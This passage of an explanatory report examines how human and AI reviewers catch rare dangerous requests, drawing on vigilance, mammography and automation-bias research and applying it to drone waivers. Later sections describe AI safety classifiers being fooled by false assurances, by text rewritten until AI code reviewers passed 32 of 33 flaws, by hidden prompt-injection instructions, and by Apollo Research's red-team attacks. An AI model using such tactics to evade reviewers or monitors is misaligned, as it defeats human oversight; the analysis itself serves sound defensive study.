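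Volunteers with no medical training tried both systems. When they looked for a T, catch trials seemed to increase hits, with weak signs of better sensitivity. When they looked for blurred discs resembling tumours, hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each. They also did not compare catch trials with a single reader working without them, so catch trials might still help an office that can't afford a second reader.

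Seeding at the rates used in these experiments would be a lot of work for a safety office. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the office would need 320 seeded cases to raise the dangerous share to 25%, as in Becker's first experiment, and about 770 to reach 44%. Someone would have to write each case convincingly, and the reviewers would have to read them all.

Airports use a cheaper method called threat image projection, which many countries require. Software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and screeners who spot it learn that it was a test. US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging.

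This is some of the little evidence from real workplaces, but the airports that adopted the system may have differed from others in other ways, and the results are hard to check because performance data is kept secret. Waiver offices could not copy the method exactly. A screener can look at the bag again once the false gun has disappeared, but a reviewer who has read an altered safety case would have to read the true version as well.

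Evidence on second readers is mixed. In the 2007 study, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a later laboratory experiment in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers in mammograms than single readers. It also cites work by Menneer and colleagues in which splitting the target types between people led to fewer missed rare targets than having one person search for all of them. An office with two reviewers per file could ask one to focus on the aircraft and the other on the people below.

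Training could help reviewers catch dangers that nobody thought to seed. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item and could then search simulated baggage effectively by ruling out what was harmless. A reviewer who knows what a battery report should contain may likewise notice when something is missing.

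### When feedback helps and when it hurts

Scores kept students attentive in two experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that feedback after every picture made people more reluctant to report rare targets. The content of the feedback probably explains much of this difference.

One in six characters in the attention experiments was a target. The score was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so each miss lowered it by 6.7 points and each false alarm by only 1.3. A student who never pressed the key would have scored zero. By contrast, feedback after every picture mostly rewards "no" answers when targets are rare.

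In the bursts and probes, people received feedback only on cases where targets were common. Becker's last experiment suggests that the targets mattered more than the feedback, because probes improved detection even without feedback. Students who received feedback did better overall (75% against 68%), but the gap was not reliably larger in the blocks with probes. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups of students.

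Telling people that they miss too many targets, even falsely, can make them more willing to report one. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, untrained volunteers looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, the researchers told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. In a second experiment, the researchers told volunteers that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average. These volunteers raised more false alarms than the control group and did not miss reliably fewer cancers.

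The same researchers also tested simpler appeals. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Reading a passage about the lives at stake reduced misses in mammograms without increasing false alarms. These experiments had only 20 people per group, and the passage may lose its effect if people read it every day.

Employers should not give reviewers false feedback, but they can use seeded test cases to give accurate feedback. A useful summary would report a reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately, at intervals, without marking each approval correct as it is made. This design follows from the experiments on pictures and flashing characters, so it would need testing on people who read documents.

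### Fewer and better alerts

Hospitals have found it fairly easy to reduce alarm noise. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues reported that a heart unit at Boston Medical Center had cut its audible monitor alarms by 89%, largely by changing the default settings. A single unit sees few emergencies, so it is much harder to establish whether nurses then caught more of them.

Sorting alerts by severity is another option. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two American teaching hospitals whose software warned about the same drug interactions. One hospital showed all the alerts in the same way, and its doctors accepted 10% of them. The other displayed them in tiers, and its doctors accepted 29%. Doctors accepted 34% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and all of them at the second, where the software did not allow overrides. A hard stop like this takes the decision away from the doctor,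 so its value depends on whether the rule behind it is right. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

An organisation that only raises the threshold for alerts will lose some true ones. The detector in the earlier example caught 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, giving it a sensitivity of about 2.9. If its threshold were raised until it flagged only 1% of safe requests, with the same sensitivity, it would catch about 73% of the dangerous ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

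| Alert setting | Warnings | Dangerous requests flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 108.5 | 9.5 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold | 17 | 7.3 | 42% |
| Two tiers: prominent | 17 | 7.3 | 42% |
| Two tiers: quiet note | 91 | 2.2 | 2% |

The stricter threshold helps only if reviewers respond much better when there are fewer warnings. If they would act on every true warning when there are 17 warnings, the stricter threshold helps only if they would act on fewer than about 76% of the true ones when there are 108. Dixon's students still responded to 93% of true alarms despite many false ones, though they could check each alarm at a glance. Tiers avoid losing the weaker warnings by showing them as quiet notes, provided that the notes do not interrupt the work.

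More specific alerts are better still, because they improve the detector's sensitivity instead of moving its threshold. For example, if a request to fly in January comes with a warning that the batteries have not been tested below freezing, the reviewer has something to check.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many designers hope to reduce automation bias by making people commit to an answer before they see the software's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's recommendation first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change it.

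The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also did not match the recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

| | First block (AI 90% right) | Last block (AI 0% right) |
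|---|---|---|
| All participants, final answers correct | 81% | 58% |
| Saw the AI's answer first | – | 65% |
| Answered first | – | 52% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block the group that did this performed worse. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. More tellingly, their first answers did not become less accurate as the AI failed. Many had the right answer and then changed it. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

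Participants lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt their own judgement. A real system would rarely fail so completely. Heart sounds are also more ambiguous than a missing battery test, so reviewers who can point to a document might be more likely to stick to their own judgement.

This result seems to conflict with the study described by Columbia DBMI, in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But people can defer less without becoming more accurate, because they may also reject good advice. The tasks also differed, since that study used pictures of skin.

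Having reviewers record an answer before they see the software's may help the organisation more than the reviewer. Suppose that reviewers working alone are right 80% of the time and make their errors independently of the software. When the software is right 90% of the time, their first answers will agree with it in 74% of cases. If the software starts to be wrong every time, agreement will fall to 20%. An office that records first answers would notice this quickly, even if no individual reviewer did. It could also send disagreements to a third person before the reviewer can defer to the software. However, reviewers would have to make an extra decision on every file.

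### Explanations, accountability and nudges

Explanations can help people check advice, but they can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. In the study of skin conditions, which had nearly 800 participants, the AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, explanations help laypeople on average once the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. That average gain would not reassure a safety office, because explanations would still reduce laypeople's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite wrong explanations, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. New reviewers may therefore need more protection from fluent summaries than experienced reviewers do.

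Accountability has had some success. In a simulated-flight experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Most waiver reviewers are already held accountable, but often for their speed.

Being watched is a weaker form of accountability. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* tested whether filming people would make them less reluctant to report rare targets. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, filming improved detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

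*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the best recent result for automated advice. In the study, 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

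The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, errors in half of the cases lowered doctors' overall scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may have offset around half of such a drop, though the comparison is rough because the two trials involved different doctors.

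The "nudge" these doctors received was a traffic light based on three other models, which amounts to a second opinion. It gave them information about the case that the control group did not have. The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from doctors taking greater care and how much from following the light. If they mostly followed the light, the remedy will fail when all the models make the same mistake. Doctors would also come to ignore the light if it often turned red on sound advice.

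### If a reviewer catches 12 of 20

Seeded test cases can also measure how well reviewers catch dangerous files, which takes far fewer cases than making danger seem common. Twenty seeded cases among 1,000 requests would raise the share of dangerous files only from 1% to about 3%, which is probably too little to change reviewers' expectations much.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of the 20. The best estimate of the true catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, the reviewer would catch 12 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This reviewer may therefore stop most dangerous requests or only about a third of them.

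| Seeded cases caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36–81% |
| 30 of 50 | 45–74% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% |
| 240 of 400 | 55–65% |

Even a reviewer who catches all 20 cases could have a true catch rate as low as 83%. A reviewer who catches 16 is not clearly better than one who catches 12, and an employer who ranked them on these figures would mostly be rewarding luck. An office of eight could give each reviewer 25 cases a year and estimate its overall catch rate to within about seven percentage points, but it would still know little about any one reviewer. A monthly score for each reviewer would depend on about two cases, too few to be useful as feedback.

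Random re-examination, as with cervical smears, is much slower than using seeded cases. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate who handles 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, will miss four. Someone who rereads a tenth of the approvals without error will find one of these misses for every 2,500 requests on average. At the FAA's pace of 450 requests a year per person, that takes more than five years. But rereading can find dangers the office did not think of, which seeded cases do not test.

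The seeded cases also have to resemble real requests so closely that reviewers cannot tell them apart. Radiologists did not recognise the 100 mammograms that Evans and colleagues slipped into their work, but an unfamiliar drone operator may look suspicious. Some seeded requests should be safe, so that the test also measures false alarms. If a reviewer approves a dangerous one, someone must intercept it before anybody acts on it.

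### Field evidence, laboratory evidence and failures

Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory: making people wait before answering, showing them each picture in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not yet looked at. A timer on the "approve" button would probably do as little. Pointing out unopened attachments might work better than the eye tracker did, because people can see part of a picture without looking straight at it but can't read an attachment they haven't opened.

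Another remedy, changing the question people are asked, worked only partly. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. A form that makes reviewers name the worst risk in every file could therefore improve what they notice without changing which requests they approve.

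| Evidence | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Some benefit in real workplaces | Threat image projection; alerts in tiers; fewer alarms (less noise, with no clear figure for catches) |
| Benefit in experiments only | Half-hour rotation; periodic scores (two of three experiments); bursts and probes; dividing the search between people; accountability for accuracy; traffic lights on AI advice |
| Mixed results | Double reading; pledges; explanations |
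| No benefit in the tests described | Catch trials in place of a second reader (no gain in sensitivity); deciding before seeing the advice; forced delays; split displays; eye-tracker prompts |

The workplace results are not necessarily stronger evidence than the experimental ones. The airports and the two hospitals with drug alerts were not randomly assigned their systems, and accepting an alert does not always prevent harm. The evidence for the doctors' traffic light is better in one respect, because the doctors who saw it were chosen at random, but they were judging fictional patients.

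A large waiver office could test a remedy by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and using seeded cases to compare the halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would need about 80 seeded cases in each half. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 in each, so small offices would have to pool their results.

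## Error rates when a human, an AI or both decide

Breaks, seeded cases and better alerts all leave the decision with a human reviewer. An organisation can instead hand some or all of the decision to an AI, in four main ways. A human can decide with the AI's advice. The AI can decide while humans audit a sample of its decisions. Both can examine every request, and either can block it. Or the AI can decide some requests and humans can decide the rest.

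### Misses that get past both

If a human and an AI both examine every request and either can block it, a dangerous request gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses, given that the AI missed)

The last term, the overlap, is the share of the AI's misses that the human also misses. It can't be calculated from their separate miss rates. Suppose the AI misses 11% of dangerous requests and the human misses 16%. If their mistakes are independent, 1.8% get past both (0.11 × 0.16). If the human misses everything the AI misses, 11% get past both and the human adds nothing. If they never miss the same request, the pair catches everything.

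In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode judged the same dangerous commands as the testers, so we can calculate how much their decisions overlapped. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. We can find how many commands both blocked and how many both allowed by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
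|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands (11.0%), and testers approved 110 of those (94.8%). Auto mode and the testers together therefore missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands and caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% caught by auto mode alone.

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only about 5% of those that auto mode missed (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%). Commands that a classifier misses are probably less blatant than the rest, so they are harder for people to catch too.

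Once an organisation has chosen its AI, a human reviewer can reduce the joint miss rate only by catching more of the cases that the AI misses. The human's overall catch rate is a poor measure of this, because it mostly reflects cases that the AI catches anyway. If training had taught the testers to recognise all 937 commands that auto mode blocked, their own catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to almost 90%, but no additional commands would have been stopped.

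### The four arrangements side by side

The next table uses invented but plausible figures for 100 dangerous requests. The AI alone catches 89. The human catches three of the 11 that the AI misses, but overrules nine correct warnings when allowed to. If they divide the work, the AI decides the 80 requests where its confidence is highest and misses four, while the human decides the other 20 and misses five.

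| Arrangement | Dangerous requests that get through (of 100) | Effect on safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides with AI advice | 17 (8 + 9) | The human can rescue those the AI would refuse |
| AI decides, humans audit a tenth of its approvals later | 11 | The AI's false alarms stand unless applicants appeal |
| Either can block | 8 | Most refusals, because both reviewers' false alarms count |
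| Cases divided | 9 (4 + 5) | Depends on who judges each group better |

A human who makes the final decision stops some requests that the AI missed and releases some that it rightly flagged. The catch rate improves only if the first group is larger. The testers would have stopped six commands that auto mode missed. If they could also have overruled auto mode, releasing seven of the 937 commands it correctly blocked would have given the pair a lower catch rate than auto mode alone.

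If either the human or the AI can block a command, together they stop at least as many dangerous commands as the AI would alone, but they can also block many more safe ones. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous and that the testers would refuse 3% of the safe ones, about the share of all prompts that users refuse in ordinary work. The testers would then refuse about 500 safe commands for each dangerous one they stopped that the AI had missed. Reviewers who know that an AI is also checking may read less carefully, which would make them miss more of the dangerous commands that the AI misses.

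Auditing after the decision does not change the miss rate, at least until someone learns from the audit. With the figures in the table and a prevalence of 1%, auditors would find one dangerous approval in about 33,000 requests. At the FAA's 2023 volume, that many requests would take more than nine years to accumulate. Auditors can still notice that an AI has started to approve obviously bad requests.

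### Why expert reviewers may add more

Most of the testers probably didn't read the command, so they couldn't have caught what the AI missed. An expert who reads the file might share far fewer of the AI's misses. If an expert caught half of the AI's misses, the joint miss rate would fall from 11% to 5.5%.

Experts may also know things that the AI doesn't. A developer knows whether a database is a disposable copy or the one that customers use, and an FAA analyst can call the operator. The testers lacked this kind of knowledge because they weren't working on projects of their own.

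Research on mammograms suggests that experts and AI can miss different things. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 of 95 cancers were missed by at least one human first reader, and eight were missed by an AI. Seven of the AI's eight misses were masses, compared with seven of the humans' 15. Four of the humans' misses were asymmetries, while the AI missed no asymmetries. These numbers are small, and the count of 15 overstates how many cancers a single radiologist would miss, because several radiologists read each case.

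An office can measure the overlap between its AI's misses and its human reviewers' misses by giving the reviewers only the seeded cases that the AI missed. If the AI misses 11% of seeded cases, a random set would need about 900 cases to include 100 that the AI missed.

### Combinations that trail the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision.

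The result of combining people and AI depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, and two of those tasks show this contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
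| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. That would explain the bird result, where the human and the AI together did better than either alone. If they are right, an expert waiver reviewer would also have a better chance of working well with an AI than the testers had.

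This comparison uses a demanding baseline, the better performer in each experiment, and an organisation may not know in advance which one that will be. Most of the experiments also measured accuracy or something similar, which can hide a low catch rate when dangerous cases are rare.

In an October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

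Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and the researchers call for controlled tests. Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. Still, the pattern appeared in two sets of studies that barely overlap, so it probably isn't limited to older AI.

### One shadow counted twice

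An experiment with radiologists helps explain why good advice can fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the chance of disease from chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

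The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes that together fit this pattern. They gave the AI's estimate about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved if it were independent evidence. They also treated it as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and judges it harmless, and the AI then reports a 30% chance of disease because of the same shadow. The radiologist may raise their estimate as though the AI had found something new.

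Professionals don't always defer to a computer. They sometimes give the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. Giving it more weight would not stop them from double counting the information they share with the AI. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this double counting mathematically and relate the value of combining human and AI judgments to how much information the two share.

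When an AI reads an applicant's safety case and rates the flight as low-risk, its rating is not independent confirmation of the safety case. Waiver reviewers who found the same document persuasive could easily count the rating as a second source of evidence.

The experiment used an AI from 2019, so the accuracy figures are out of date. It also measured accuracy against expert opinion, not the patients' eventual diagnoses. But the double counting comes from how people combine evidence, and a better AI that reads the same file would not prevent it.

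### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy for the X-rays would assign most cases to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would review only about half of the cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) later tested such a division in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They had American adults judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the chance that each statement was true. The AI decided when its rating was below 33% or above 69%, and people, who could see its rating, decided the rest. In August 2026 the researchers added estimates for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, based on how people had responded to ratings in the original experiment.

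| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o | Correct with GPT-5.6 Sol (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | – |
| People, shown the AI's rating | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Cases divided | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked best with both models, but the gain over the AI alone shrank to 0.3 percentage points with the newer model. The share of statements that people should judge also fell, from about 46% to 14%. When people decided, hiding the AI's rating made almost no difference (74.7% against 74.9%), so most of the benefit came from choosing who judged each statement rather than from giving people advice.

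People lost accuracy on the easy statements because they sometimes overruled a confident AI that was right. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. The participants were also members of the public, who had less to contribute than experts would.

A waiver office could not copy the cut-offs, because they suit a task where both mistakes are equally bad, so the difficult cases are those near 50%. If approving a dangerous request is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, approval is better only when the chance of danger is below 1%. Humans should therefore review the requests that the AI rates near 1%, perhaps from 0.3% to 3%. The office would need thousands of past cases with known answers to check whether such low ratings were accurate.

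Division also has a weakness that average accuracy hides. If the AI is confident that a dangerous request is safe, no human sees it.

### A field test with 105,934 women

The largest randomised test described here used AI to decide how many people reviewed each case. In Sweden's public breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

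According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader each, and the reading workload fell by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the number of cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the remaining results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

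| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. They were the trial's main measure because they include cancers that no reader noticed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This was enough to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, which was the trial's aim, but not that AI reduces interval cancers.

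The catch rate rose while false alarms stayed the same, so the readers had not simply become more willing to flag cases. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they could tell positive cases from negative ones, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

The AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may never have harmed the patient, although finding them raises the catch rate. The European position paper argues that most were worth finding, because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

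MASAI is good evidence that AI can direct human attention to where it is most useful. It doesn't show that AI can clear cases alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

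Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, resembles the arrangement in which either reviewer can object. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A waiver office could likewise send a disputed request to a panel instead of refusing it at once, which would limit the harm from false alarms.

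Waiver offices would find it harder to build and test such a system, because they have few confirmed cases for an AI to learn from and seldom find out which dangerous requests they missed.

### Assurances that an AI accepts

AI reviewers don't tire as a session goes on, but they make mistakes that resemble those of human reviewers. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models defer to another program. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, using notes that seemed to come from an analysis tool. Some notes were false. For example, one note described a safety check on line 12, but anyone reading that line could see there wasn't one.

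False assurances of this kind lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. One model's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

This asymmetry matters for waivers because a safety case consists largely of assurances. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed worked better. When the notes were false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. A waiver office could have one AI check each claim in a safety case against the test reports before another judges the whole request.

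The study covered 11 model configurations, most with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and each model received a single function in isolation. One of the reasoning models was not misled at all. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for the best current models.

Applicants can also adapt their text to the reviewer. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who kept rewriting the descriptions attached to code changes until AI review systems in commercial use let through 32 of 33 real flaws. A drone operator could test and revise drafts on a similar AI in the same way, without writing anything false. Wording that persuades an AI reviewer once will probably work again on the next application, whereas eight human analysts would not all react alike.

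Some attackers hide instructions to the AI in a document. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. About 6% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent review mode. The 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so the success rate against Anthropic's models on new scenarios could still be a few percent.

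### Hazards that nobody asked about

An AI can also overlook a danger because its instructions mention a different one. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each including a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem in only 8% of cases, and the best of the first four models did so in 53%.

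Among newer models, GPT-5 never mentioned the problem in the nine usable cases with the nodule request, but Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, even when told to report only the nodule. How a model is trained therefore seems to matter more than its general ability. People have the same weakness. Shin recalls an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

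An AI that checks a waiver request against a checklist might answer every item correctly but never mention that the flight path crosses a school. Shin addressed this problem in scans by having a second model read the same description and look for anything important that the first report had left out. The second model recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases and raised false alerts on three of 24 scans with nothing to find. With so few cases, the true recovery rate could be as low as 86%.

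### Shared errors and unfamiliar cases

A second AI helps only if it catches things the first one misses. Shared mistakes are a particular problem when an AI reviews requests from an AI agent. An agent usually avoids commands it recognises as dangerous, so the dangerous commands it does request will often be ones it has misjudged. A reviewer built on the same model may misjudge them too.

The tester experiment could not measure this, because the experimenters chose the dangerous commands. Auto mode did miss a larger share of the real actions in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, but there were only 52 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing a reviewer from another company may reduce the overlap in errors, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families can still make similar errors, though they don't estimate how often. The same problem could arise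 with waivers if the applicant's AI omits a hazard and the agency's AI also misses it.

Fixed rules offer some protection. Anthropic has instructed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, however convincing the agent's reasons seem. These rules work only if the classifier correctly identifies the action.

Unfamiliar dangers are harder to plan for, because people usually test an AI on dangers that somebody has thought of. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to address this by attacking auto mode with invented harmful actions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. Anthropic then improved the classifier, which caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples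 Anthropic had seen. But Apollo designed both sets of attacks, and a real danger might resemble neither.

An office that uses the AI's confidence to decide which requests go to a human is especially likely to miss unfamiliar dangers, because an AI can be confident about a kind of aircraft or battery it has never encountered. The office could send the first request of each new kind to a human, whatever the AI's confidence. The human could still miss the danger, since people also find only a small share of the rarest targets they search for. But a human reviewer who doesn't understand a new battery can ask the manufacturer for test results before deciding, and the office could require an AI reviewer to do the same.

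## Authority, accountability and the law on waivers

Even if an AI caught more dangerous requests than any reviewer in an office, the office would still have to decide whether to let it approve waivers on its own. Final authority is the power to approve or refuse a waiver without further review before the decision takes effect. Whoever holds it decides which people to expose to a risk, and error rates do not determine who should have that power.

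### Why a person might keep the final decision

One reason to leave the decision with a person is that someone must answer for the risk. The public can demand reasons from an official and dismiss or prosecute one who was reckless. An official who expects this has a motive to look for problems before signing. After the Challenger accident, a commission could ask Lawrence Mulloy why he had waived his own launch constraint six times. Nobody can dismiss or prosecute an AI, and its account of its reasons may not describe what drove its decision.

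An agency head could answer for the AI instead, as a manufacturer answers for faulty brakes. That seems adequate for routine requests. But the head would be answering for an overall miss rate, and could truthfully say they had never heard of a particular flight that crashed. The case for requiring a named person is therefore strongest for waivers that could lead to a death, provided there are few enough for that person to know each one.

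Another argument is based on the fact that a waiver often benefits the applicant by exposing other people to a danger they never agreed to. On this view, those people are owed the judgement of someone who understands what a death means, has weighed their interests against the applicant's and can explain why the risk is fair. A low miss rate can't replace that judgement, just as an accurate forecast of verdicts couldn't replace a trial.

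The people under a flight path may care more about not being hit than about having a human judge the request. If a human would approve 16 of every 100 dangerous requests and an AI only 11, choosing the human would allow five additional dangerous flights. A human reviewer who signs without reading also hasn't judged the request.

An AI may also share faults with what it reviews, especially if the applicant used the same model to write the file. Its misses may then come in clusters, which a count of misses would not reveal. Suppose an AI and a group of eight analysts each miss 11% of dangerous requests. The analysts' misses will probably be scattered, because different people overlook different things. The AI might catch nearly all other dangerous requests but approve every one involving a certain type of battery, and every other office using the same model would approve those too.

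Human reviewers can share blind spots too, and a developer who finds a fault in an AI can correct it in every copy at once. The risk of shared faults is therefore a reason for an independent check, but that check does not have to be human.

### When a signature protects nobody

Supporters of giving AI final authority over some classes of request argue that a nominal human check achieves little. With Anthropic's testers checking commands as well, the share of dangerous commands stopped was only 0.6 percentage points higher than with auto mode alone. Supporters say such a check adds little protection and hides the fact that the AI made the decision, because a person's name is on it. Managers then have less reason to test the AI, because they can point to the human reviewer. If the AI openly had final authority, someone would have to defend its error rate.

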